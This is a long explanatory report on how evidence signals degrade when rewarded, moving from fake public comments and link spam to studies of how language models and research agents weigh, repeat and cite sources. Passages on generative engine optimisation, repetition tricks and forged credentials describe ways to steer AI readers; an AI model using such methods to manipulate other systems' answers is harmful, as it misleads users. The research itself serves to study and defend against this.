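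The Attorney General made three lead generators (Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media) pay $4.4 million in fines and forfeited gains, according to Law Street Media, in *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. That is close to what the broadband companies had paid for the whole campaign. A loss of that size may not deter lead generators who expect to get caught less than half the time. The penalties came in 2021, about four years after the comments, and fell on the contractors. The investigation found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

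### Too many claims to check

Language models remove the effort of writing a claim but don't change the penalty for a false one. A cover letter was useful evidence mainly because it took effort to write, so it lost much of its value, while companies still face the same penalties for false statements in their annual reports.

But a penalty can deter less when easier writing increases the number of claims. Suppose the product-safety regulator has enough staff to check 100 filings a year, and a check always exposes a false claim. With 300 filings a year, the regulator has a one-in-three chance of catching a heater company that lies, which was enough to deter the company in the earlier example. If software helps companies submit 1,000 filings a year, the chance falls to one in ten, and lying becomes profitable even though the fine is the same.

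Similarly, on Freelancer.com, the average number of applications for a job rose from 29 to 63 between Galdin and Silbert's two periods, but the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. Language models may not explain the whole increase, because the number of freelancers also grew while the number of jobs fell. Cui and colleagues did not see a large jump in applications after the site launched its writing tool. They suggest this may be because the site limited applications, allowing free members only six a month.

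A limit like this burdens honest and dishonest applicants equally, so in Spence's model it wouldn't help employers tell them apart. But it can reduce applications to a number that employers can read properly. The effort of writing used to help keep numbers down in the same way, even where employers couldn't use it to tell who was being truthful.

Some kinds of claim are naturally limited in number. A listed company files one annual report a year however quickly it can write, and a drug company can't apply to sell a drug without running trials first. Nothing similar limits public comments. Software may also reduce the work of checking, in which case regulators could keep up. Before an automated researcher trusts a document more because its author could be penalized for false statements, it should find out how many such documents the same office received and how many of them anyone examined.

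## Web links and what happens when a signal is rewarded

Cover letters lost much of their value to employers within about two years of ChatGPT's release. But Google has used links between web pages to rank search results since the late 1990s, and people have tried to exploit this for almost as long.

### How PageRank works

Google's original method, PageRank, treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula as

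*r*(*p*) = *α* × Σ *r*(*q*)/*ω*(*q*) + (1 − *α*)/*N*.

Here *r*(*p*) is the score of page *p*, the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, *ω*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, and *N* is the number of pages on the web. The constant *α* is usually 0.85, so a page passes on 85% of its score through its links, and every page also receives a small fixed amount.

Suppose the web has only three pages, belonging to the heater company, a consumer magazine and a testing laboratory. The magazine links to both of the others, the company links to the laboratory, and the laboratory links to the magazine. Each page receives a fixed score of 0.15/3 = 0.05. The laboratory also gets 85% of the company's score and 85% of half the magazine's score.

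Since every score depends on the others, a computer starts with a guess, such as one-third each, and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. The first round gives the laboratory 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.167 + 0.333) = 0.475, the magazine 0.333 and the company 0.192. The final scores are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The magazine and the company have one incoming link each, but the magazine's comes from the laboratory, which has the highest score and links to no other page.

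A link takes seconds to add, so effort never made it a useful signal. In the early years, most people linked to a page because they thought their readers would find it useful. Nobody paid them to do it, and they had little reason to recommend a bad page. Links were informative because hardly anyone had a motive to fake them, as with the disclaimers on the depression websites.

### Link farms and TrustRank

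According to *Topical TrustRank*, for most searches people look only at the first screen of results, typically the top ten. More visitors can mean more profit for a commercial site, so links became worth money once search engines used them to help decide which pages reached that screen. Some people built link farms, which are large groups of bogus pages that all link to one target. Others posted links to their own sites on unmoderated message boards. Site owners also bought or traded links, which now counts as spam under Google's rules.

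The three-page web shows why a link farm works. Suppose the heater company replaces its link to the laboratory with a link to a new junk page, which links only back to the company. The company's score rises to 0.42, while the magazine's falls to 0.11 and the laboratory's to 0.08. The company goes from last to first although nobody else thinks any better of it. On the real web, one junk page would make almost no difference, but a spammer can create thousands. People originally considered PageRank highly resistant to spam partly because a single page has so little effect.

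Search engines employed staff to look for spam pages and stopped indexing the ones they found. Gyöngyi and colleagues call this process very expensive and slow. Removal from the index also punishes an offending business that has spent years building up its site much more than a spammer who can set up another site the next day.

TrustRank, their alternative, needs people to inspect only a small set of sites. It works like PageRank, except that the fixed amount goes only to "seed" sites that an expert has approved. Every other site gets its score through a chain of links from a seed. In the small web with the junk page, suppose the expert approves only the laboratory.

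| Page | PageRank before the junk page | PageRank after | TrustRank after | TrustRank if the magazine also drops its link to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Magazine | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Heater company | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Junk page | – | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0 |

Creating more junk pages no longer helps the company, because the new pages have no trust of their own to pass on. But the company still ranks first if it has one link from a page the laboratory trusts, because it and the junk page pass that trust back and forth. TrustRank therefore makes bogus links nearly worthless and links from respectable sites more valuable, including to people willing to buy them.

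Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. They inspected 1,250 candidates and chose 178 as seeds. A seed had to be free of spam and have a clearly identifiable authority behind it, such as a government body, a university or a company. The researchers required this because they thought such sites were less likely to deteriorate over time.

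"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" divided sites into 20 groups by PageRank, each with 5% of the total score, and sampled 50 sites from each group. Of the 748 usable sites, 135 (18%) were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest group and 50% in the ninth and tenth. Ranking the sites by TrustRank instead left virtually no spam in the top five groups.

One of the researchers judged all the sites himself, which could have biased the results, though he had learned how to judge them by watching search engine staff. A more important limitation is that the spammers had built their sites to exploit other ranking methods. The test shows that TrustRank would have worked well on the web of 2003, but not how well it would have worked after spammers adapted to it. TrustRank also gives no trust to a good new site that nobody has linked to, and more than a third of the sites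 in the crawl had no incoming links.

Links kept some value despite spam. In the same year that spam made up almost a fifth of a high-ranking group, PageRank still correlated moderately with the quality of depression websites. How much a signal deteriorates probably depends on how much people in a field stand to gain from gaming it. The incentive to influence search results remains. An article in ProMarket describes search engine optimisation as a $74 billion industry, although much of that work is legitimate.

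### Why higher stakes make a signal less informative

In Spence's model, education separates able workers from less able ones because able workers find it easier to get. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik consider what happens when people also differ, for reasons unrelated to quality, in how easily they can produce the signal. In their terms, a person's "natural action" is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their "gaming ability" is how easily they can exceed it. For a website, the natural action could be how relevant it is to a search, and gaming ability could be its owner's skill at search engine optimisation. In slides from 2020, Frankel and Kartik also count willingness to cheat as part of gaming ability.

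A simple version of the idea appears in Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). The reader sees only a signal,

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *η* is the natural action, *γ* is gaming ability, *β* is the weight the reader puts on the signal, and *m* is how easy the signal is to manipulate.

The more a search engine relies on a signal, the more the signal reflects the site owner's skill at gaming it. Suppose one website about heaters has a quality of 6 and a gaming ability of 1, and another has a quality of 4 and a gaming ability of 5. With *m* set to 1 and a weight of 0.2 on the signal, the signal is 6.2 for the first site and 5 for the second. At a weight of 0.5, it is 6.5 for both, and at a weight of 1, it is 7 for the first and 9 for the second.

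Gaming does no harm in this model if everyone is equally good at it, because both sites' signals rise by the same amount and the better site stays ahead. The signal loses information because some people game it much more than others. This is a reason to worry about signals that only large or unscrupulous organisations are able or willing to manipulate.

*Muddled Information* also finds that showing the signal to more people can make it less informative for those who already use it. For example, if automated researchers start rewarding companies for what appears in safety filings, the filings could become less useful to the regulator.

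### Deliberately underweighting a signal

A reader can respond to gaming by collecting new data and changing the weight they put on the signal. People then adjust how much they game, and the reader adjusts again, until the weight matches the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik show that the reader can do better by committing to a lower weight.

In the paper's main numerical example, quality and gaming ability have equal variance and are unrelated, and *m* is 1. The weights in the table below come from that example, and the paper's formulas give the other columns. The error is in units of the variance of quality, so a reader who ignores the signal and always guesses the average quality has an error of 1.

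| What the reader does | Weight | Variation in the signal due to quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Keeps updating until the weight fits the data | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Uses the weight that was right before anyone gamed | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

The reader in the last row does as badly as one who ignores the signal. The reader who keeps updating does much better, but could reduce the error by about another 9% by lowering the weight to 0.59. A small reduction from 0.68 barely worsens the fit, because 0.68 fits the data best, but it immediately makes people game the signal less.

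The reader then has to keep the weight at 0.59. Once people have responded to that weight, their signals are informative enough to justify a weight of 0.74, but if people expect the reader to raise it, they will go back to gaming and the benefit will disappear.

This strategy works only for a reader large enough to influence what people do. Frankel and Kartik give Google as an example, in contrast to a bank in a competitive market, which would lose out to its rivals if it ignored some of the information in credit scores. An automated researcher with a few hundred users is more like the bank. It should use the weight that best fits current data, because no company will rewrite its filings to influence so small a reader. The developer of a model that hundreds of millions of people use may be more like Google, especially if other developers follow the same policy.

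The advice can also reverse. If a college gives more weight to a test, students may study harder and learn something, so the college may want to encourage this. If the heater company responds to machine readers by running more safety tests, the readers should want to reward it. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised, and it supports the direction of the adjustment much better than any particular size for it.

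### Publishing the rule

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can spend resources to change how he looks. The Jury wants to classify people by what they were like before they changed anything.

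In their opening example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do better. If it admits children on that basis, parents can buy books they will never read. Suppose the school wants families that naturally have at least 100 books, a place is worth $500 to every family, and a book costs $10. If the school sets the cut-off at 100, any family with at least 51 books can profitably buy enough to qualify. If it sets the cut-off at 149, a family with 100 books will spend $490 on 49 more, but a family with 99 would have to spend $500 and won't bother.

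The higher cut-off sorts the families perfectly, but families that already qualified may have to buy up to 49 useless books. An honest family that doesn't know it should buy extra books, or refuses to, loses its place. The method also relies on every family valuing a place equally. If rich families would pay up to $1,000, those with 50 books could reach 149 as well, and the school would have the problem that Frankel and Kartik describe.

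Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn near-optimal rules when costs have a fairly simple structure, as in the book example. With more general costs, even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding a rule that no small change would improve can also be intractable, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Both intractability results are worst-case, so they don't rule out finding good rules in practice.

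The researchers also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of how hard it would be for spammers to change their messages. It outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the model was inaccurate. One feature they treated as hard to change was a link to malware, because a message without it no longer serves the spammer's purpose. A reader can look for similar features in other sources. For example, a company that wants to exaggerate its profit can freely change the tone of its annual report, but it eventually has to state a false profit.

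Hardt and colleagues point out that keeping the rule secret is an unreliable alternative, because people can often work out a rule by watching whom it accepts. Anyone can do this with an AI search engine by asking it questions and seeing which pages it cites.

### The filing example when companies respond

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, half of them true, regulatory filings contained 60% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones. Suppose automated researchers learn this and start trusting filings, and companies notice. Filings now contain the same true claims as before, but 45% of the false ones.

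| | Before companies respond | After companies respond |
|---|---|---|
| True claims in filings | 300 | 300 |
| False claims in filings | 75 | 225 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.33 |
| Chance that a filed claim is true | 80% | 57% |
| Chance that an unfiled claim is true | 32% | 42% |

A researcher that keeps using the old ratio will still be 80% sure of every filed claim, even though 43% of them are now false. It will also be too suspicious of claims that appear only elsewhere.

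A false filing can become profitable even if the penalty stays the same. In the earlier deterrence example, the heater company would gain 100,000 from a false claim and lose 200,000 on average, so lying didn't pay. If AI recommendations based on the filing raise the gain to 250,000, the gain exceeds the average loss. The regulator would then have to catch about 42% of false claims to deter the company, up from about 17%.

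A very large reader could try Frankel and Kartik's strategy. Suppose it commits to treating filed claims as only 60% likely to be true, and this reduces the reward enough that only 25% of false claims appear in filings. Filed claims are then 71% likely to be true, so the reader is deliberately underconfident, but its average squared error across all 1,000 claims still falls from 0.244 to 0.223, assuming it judges unfiled claims correctly in both cases. We don't know whether companies would respond this much.

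### Pages written for AI search

AI search engines, such as ChatGPT with web search, answer a question in prose and cite a few pages. Being cited brings less traffic than a good position in ordinary search results. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) mentions an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of people who saw an AI summary clicked a source it cited, while 15% clicked an ordinary result when there was no summary. But another analysis found that visitors from AI search were 23 times as likely to do what the site's owner wanted, such as buy something. A company may also benefit when the answer repeats its claim, even if nobody clicks.

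Generative engine optimisation is the practice of changing pages so that generative search engines use them more. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced it in 2024 by rewriting pages and measuring how visible they became in answers written from a fixed set of sources. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) uses their measures of how much of an answer relates to a source and how prominently that part appears. The rewriting methods it compares include adding citations to credible sources, repeating words from the question and making the prose more fluent. All three changes can be made without making a page more accurate, so the 2025 study separately scores the quality of the answers, including whether the citations support the claims.

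A citation also doesn't fully measure influence. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) examined 21,143 citations from ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity, and found that how many sources a system cites is very different from how much it uses each one.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what earns citations. Over 90 days, Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, to questions about home internet in the United States and about specialised business software.

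Consultants often advise companies to add features such as author boxes and lists of frequently asked questions. In the home internet data, pages with a question list had 18% more citations than other pages, and those with a named author had 15% more. But when Chen and Koudas compared pages from the same website, neither feature was associated with a significant increase in citations. Widely cited websites use these features more. Question lists, for example, appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter.

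Within a website, matching the question seemed to matter. Pages had about 14% more citations for each standard deviation by which their titles matched the questions better, and 16% more for a better-matching paragraph. But the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, while how often and how prominently a page came up in ChatGPT's own searches explained 32%. These searches change constantly, and when the researchers asked the same question twice in a day, the cited pages overlapped by only 15%. This probably makes it harder to target a particular answer.

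Links still have some influence. Among pages on the same website, each standard deviation increase in the number of other sites linking to a page went with 34% more citations from Gemini, but only 4% more from ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas counted the links after the citations, so some sites may have linked to a page because an AI system had cited it.

If AI search relies less on links and more on how well a page matches a question, it could be easier to game in one respect. A company needs other people's help to get genuine links, but it can write a page called "Are our heaters safe?" on its own. Chen and Koudas didn't check whether the cited pages were accurate, so their results show what the systems reward but not how much misinformation this produces. They also used small, cheap models, which may choose sources differently from the best models.

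The advice may do some damage even if it doesn't work. If thousands of companies add author boxes because a consultant told them to, readers will learn even less about a page from its author box than they do now.

### Which signals should last

Frankel and Kartik's results suggest that a reader with several signals should reduce the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. They give the example of credit scores, where the length of someone's credit history may deserve relatively more weight than how much of their available credit they are using now. A borrower can quickly reduce current credit use by paying off a card, while a long credit history takes years to build.

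By the same reasoning, an author's long public record should hold up better than a biography, and a complete set of trial results better than a list of references. Links should fall in between, depending on who controls the linking page.

Penalties for falsehood should also keep a signal fairly reliable when it is rewarded, because they make false claims more expensive without burdening honest companies. But people differ in how much they fear a penalty, just as they differ in skill at search engine optimisation. A shell company that can't afford the fine has a high gaming ability in Frankel and Kartik's sense. As the reward for false filings rises, such companies will probably make up a larger share of filers.

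A serious objection is that penalties deter very little when they are rarely enforced. Clinical trial sponsors ignored billions of dollars in potential fines that nobody collected. If automated researchers make filings more valuable and companies file more of them, lying becomes more rewarding and less likely to be caught. A signal that was hard to fake when few machines relied on it could then become easy to fake, even if the law stays the same.

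This is less of a problem when the people who check a claim also gain more as the stakes rise. A regulator's budget doesn't grow when a false claim about a heater becomes more profitable, but a rival manufacturer losing customers to the claim has more reason to test the heater and publish the result. Opposing lawyers and short sellers have similar incentives. Their accusations can also be false, so an automated researcher would still have to examine the evidence. But it has more reason to trust a filing if someone who would profit from finding a mistake has had the data and enough time to look for one.

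## What language models go by when sources disagree

Language models learn in training to prefer some sources to others, without being told to. Companies that write pages for AI search are trying to exploit these preferences. Researchers usually study the preferences by giving a model competing or contradictory sources, changing one thing about the sources, and seeing whether the model's choice changes.

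### Relevance and style

An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), used 238 contested questions in its main test, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. Wan and colleagues collected passages from real web pages. For each question, they gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and recorded its answer. They tested GPT-4, Claude v1 Instant, and the open models LLaMA-2, Vicuna and WizardLM.

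They then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective made little difference or made the models less likely to side with a passage. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question made them considerably more likely to side with it. Unlike people, these models weren't swayed by a professional-looking page, but their preference for text that states its relevance is just as easy to exploit.

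This doesn't mean that the models ignored who was speaking, because they saw only the text, without the web address or date, and the prompt told them to use nothing else. All five models are long out of date, but relevance still seems to matter, since Chen and Koudas found in 2026 that AI search engines cited pages more often when their titles matched the question.

### Governments, newspapers and strangers

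In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the source itself makes a difference when sources disagree. They used 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, all released in 2025 or earlier. They invented all the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users, because a model may have absorbed opinions about real newspapers in training. They also invented the facts, so no model could already know the answer.

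Each question came with two tables about the same fictional person, building or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave each answer, first without sources, then with a source added to each table. Suppose a model gives the first table's answer a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when the first table comes from a government agency and the second from a social media user. Its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Every pair appeared in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position.

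All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while an academic title made only a slight difference.

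This order is a reasonable default, because a civil registry is probably right about someone's date of birth more often than a stranger online. But it doesn't suit every question. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to find out. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually expressed the same preference they had shown with the tables, but more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, they clearly expressed the opposite preference. Even when they could say that the question couldn't be answered, most models still picked a side in most cases, although nothing in the tables showed which version was right.

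### Saying it twice

The preference for institutions was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues took a conflict between a government agency and a social media user and showed the user's table twice. The second copy came from the same user, so it added no evidence, but it moved the models' preferences towards the user by 30 points on average, and all 13 models then favoured the user. For example, the small model Gemma 3 4B had preferred the agency by about 3 points, and repetition moved it about 33 points towards the user.

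The researchers also tested a real majority of two social media users. When each user had a separate copy of the table, preferences moved by 34 points, and again every model preferred the users' information. When both users' names appeared above a single copy, preferences moved by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's information. So the models responded mostly to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many sources supported it.

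A careful reader would give more weight to a source's credibility than to how often a claim is repeated. Doing the opposite is a serious weakness in an automated researcher, because copies are common on the web, such as press reports of a single court complaint or repeat publications of one drug trial. Telling models to consider the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't fully restore their original ranking of the sources.

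These models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and the copies were identical. Software can easily delete exact duplicates, but not ten articles that describe the same complaint in different words. More recent systems may have a similar problem. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, cite a benchmark called DeepHalluBench, in which research agents favoured evidence they found early or repeatedly.

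### Real publishers and real shops

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 small and mid-sized models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, treat sources they already know. In one experiment, models chose between two research papers with the same content but different journal names. They chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. This is sensible, since a medical journal's reputation is weak evidence of the quality of computer vision research.

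The models judged other credentials less sensibly. They consistently preferred journals with a higher citation index, but some preferred news sources with more followers while others preferred sources with fewer. They also responded differently to the year a source was "established in" than to its equivalent age in years. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given its name, but only 53% of the time when given its X handle. A model that doesn't connect a handle with its owner could also be misled by an impostor's handle.

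Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When they swapped the outlets' names between the articles, the models' choices shifted towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Telling the models not to be biased towards any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

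Newer models have such preferences too. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, 4,822 requests to find products, hotels or academic papers through live web search. They compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and counted a website as preferred if a model chose its items significantly more often than average.

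They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from a website the model tended to avoid, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the websites were swapped, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. These figures count only cases where the model chose exactly one of the two items.

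The 68% could partly reflect real advantages that the list of requirements missed, such as a fuller description. Song and colleagues tested this by swapping the websites' names and addresses while keeping the descriptions the same. The same academic paper was 9 to 21 percentage points more likely to win under a preferred name, depending on the model. For products, the difference was 19 to 65 points.

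Another experiment shows how training can produce such a preference. The researchers trained three small models to pick the better of two products, each labelled with the name of an invented shop. In one version, a particular shop had the better product in 80% of the examples. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time even when the two were equally good. They used the shop's name as a shortcut because it had usually gone with the right answer, though nobody had rewarded them for choosing the shop itself.

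A shortcut like this works as long as the shop has better products. It fails if the shop gets worse and the model doesn't detect the change. A source that earned its reputation before a model's training could mislead the model in the same way. Better models may not solve this, since Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, and Song and colleagues found stronger ones in newer Qwen and Llama models than in older ones.

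Models also use the source to fill in missing information. When a product description gave no price, some models' outputs justified the choice of a preferred shop by its usually low prices. Adding the same acceptable price to both descriptions weakened the preference by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested, but most still strongly favoured the preferred shop.

### Human authors and human users

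Some labels describe the author instead of the publisher. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, told three models whether a person or an AI had written each source document. The labels changed the quality of the models' citations by 3% to 18%, and the models could be biased towards documents labelled as human-written. Anyone can claim that a person wrote a page. Editors discovered this after they published articles credited to Margaux Blanchard, a journalist who apparently does not exist.

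In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of deference, towards the user. When the user's statement conflicted with a document from a database, the six models they tested tended to favour the user's statement, even when it was wrong. So mentioning a rumour when asking an automated researcher to investigate it may make the rumour more likely to end up in the answer.

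### Deferring to authority without recognising the truth

A label of authority can make a model accept more claims without making it better at telling true claims from false ones. Suppose a model is given 100 true and 100 false claims about heaters and rates 40 of each as true. The words "official record" are then added to all 200, and it rates 80 of each as true. Half of the claims it accepts are still false, because the label is equally common on true and false claims and so has a likelihood ratio of 1.

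In October 2026, Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested something close to this in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*. Their AI agents handled tasks such as deciding whether to pay an expense claim after reading a message that someone had approved it. The message was true in half the cases, but its text was the same either way. In some versions, the message included authenticated delegation, meaning proof that the sender was genuine and had the authority to approve the payment.

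This credential made Claude Sonnet 5 act on false messages 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 3 Super 33 to 38 points. Both models also acted on true messages more often, by similar amounts. The gap between true and false messages never exceeded about 4 points in either direction.

Neither the agents nor a person could have told the two kinds of message apart, so the experiment shows that the credential made the models more willing to act, not that they overlooked evidence. In a well-run company, genuine approvals may be true much more often than unsigned messages, so relying on them would make sense. But the models would presumably trust the credential just as much if dishonest people learned to obtain it.

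The credential also combined the sender's identity with authority to approve the payment. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues mostly varied what the agent saw about the sender's identity, without granting any authority, and the results were erratic. A verified identity made no difference to Claude, which never acted on the false messages, or to Llama 4 Maverick, which acted on 98% of them. Nemotron went from acting on 50% of false messages to none, but it became about as reluctant to act on true ones. Metadata that gave the sender no authority made Nemotron act on 83% of both true and false messages. Developers who add information about sources to a prompt can't assume the model will use it as intended.

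A model might also give a claim more authority because of how the claim reaches it. When an AI agent looks something up, it receives the answer as a "tool result", which looks more official than a sentence in the conversation. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested this in August 2026 with one model, Claude Opus 5, and one artificial task. The model had to give the colour code for an item or abstain, and some of the codes it saw were wrong.

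When the wrong code appeared in an earlier statement by the assistant, the model never repeated it in 46 usable trials. When the code appeared in a tool result, the model repeated it in 14 of 24 trials, but in only 7 of 24 when Bronder reran the test four days later. Marking the record "unchecked" and adding other details didn't help. The model still gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, and it gave the right one in only 3 of 12, down from 11 of 12.

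A third test suggests that putting a claim in a tool result doesn't in itself make a model more likely to repeat it. The prompt announced that two records would follow and told the model to read both. The model repeated the wrong code in 60 of 60 trials when the code was in plain text and in 57 of 60 when it was in a tool result. The model may have treated whatever the prompt told it to read as the answer. In a separate run with somewhat different instructions, the model could check the code with a reliable tool. It did so in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong answer. The different instructions make the comparison inexact, but the result suggests that a current model will check a claim when checking is easy.

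The labels in all these experiments took almost no effort to write. A researcher typed "government agency" or swapped two newspapers' names, and no source had gone to any trouble or stood to lose anything by being wrong. So the experiments test how models respond to the appearance of authority, not whether models can recognise costly engagement or whether it is a good guide to the truth.

A direct test would need real claims with known answers, some of them from documents whose authors faced a penalty or a hostile check. The antidepressant trials Turner reviewed would be a good source. If a model's answers matched the 11 misleading journal articles rather than the FDA's conclusions, the model would be following the wrong signal. Current models may have been trained on Turner's paper, so trials too recent to be in their training data would make a better test.

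### What research agents cite

Experiments with two or three sources may not predict what happens when a model searches the web. Sharma and Suchdev asked two research agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, 18 times each, without telling them which sources to use. The agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave 94% of its citations to nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings, which it opened and searched. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 cited 391 sources across its 18 reports, and although it could have opened them, it wrote every report from the search results alone.

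So at least one current agent goes to company filings without being told to. But financial analysts constantly cite filings, so the agent might not look for a court docket or an FDA review when asked about another subject. The two agents also had different tools and settings, so the models alone may not explain the difference. Sharma and Suchdev did not check whether the reports' financial claims were correct.

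Other researchers have checked whether the cited pages support the claims in the reports. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research products in August 2025. An AI judge decided which of the listed sources supported each statement.

| Product | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations that supported their statement | One-sided answers to debate questions |
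|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 13% | 79% | 55% |
| Gemini deep research | 54% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-5 web search | 59% | 31% | 70% |
| YouChat deep research | 75% | 72% | 63% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90% | 62% | 95% |
| Perplexity deep research | 98% | 58% | 63% |

The judge agreed only moderately with human raters on whether a source supported a statement (a correlation of 0.62), so small differences in the table mean little. The highest figures are also hard to believe. Perplexity's answers contained about six citations each, more than half of them accurate, yet almost none of the relevant statements had any support. For that to be true, most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant. The gap between GPT-5 deep research and the rest is probably too large to be the result of judging errors, and it shows that products available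 at the same time differed greatly.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC tested newer models. They gave 14 models web search and drew on 130 research questions. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim. These are the results for seven of the models.

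| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Nearly all the citations had a working link to a relevant page, but such a link is a surface feature. Seeing that the page is on the right subject tells a reader very little about whether it contains the claim. Newer models were not consistently better. Support rose from 52% to 59% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but fell between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and between GPT-5.2 and 5.4. All of these models now have successors that the study didn't cover.

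When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 steps to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

Some of the scoring rules were harsh. A citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and a claim failed if the AI judge was unsure. The judge saw at most 5,000 characters of each page when it scored relevance. If the same limit applied to checking claims, the judge would have missed support deep inside long documents such as 10-Ks, and models that cited them would have scored lower than they should have.

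Neither audit tested whether the sources were correct. An agent would get full marks for a citation if it accurately repeated a false press release, and no marks if it reported a true figure from an audited filing but linked to the wrong page.

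## Teaching automated researchers to use filings, rulings and accountable authors

One way to make a model rely on better sources is to remove the worse ones before it answers. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested this in *AuthorityBench* with 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. For each question, they collected ten web pages from a mix of sites with high and low PageRank. Each of five models answered from all ten pages, from only the pages it rated most relevant, and from only the pages whose sites it rated most authoritative. When rating authority, the models saw only the web address.

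| Model | All ten pages | Three most relevant | Three most authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 52% | 69% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 45% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 42% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 55% | 72% |

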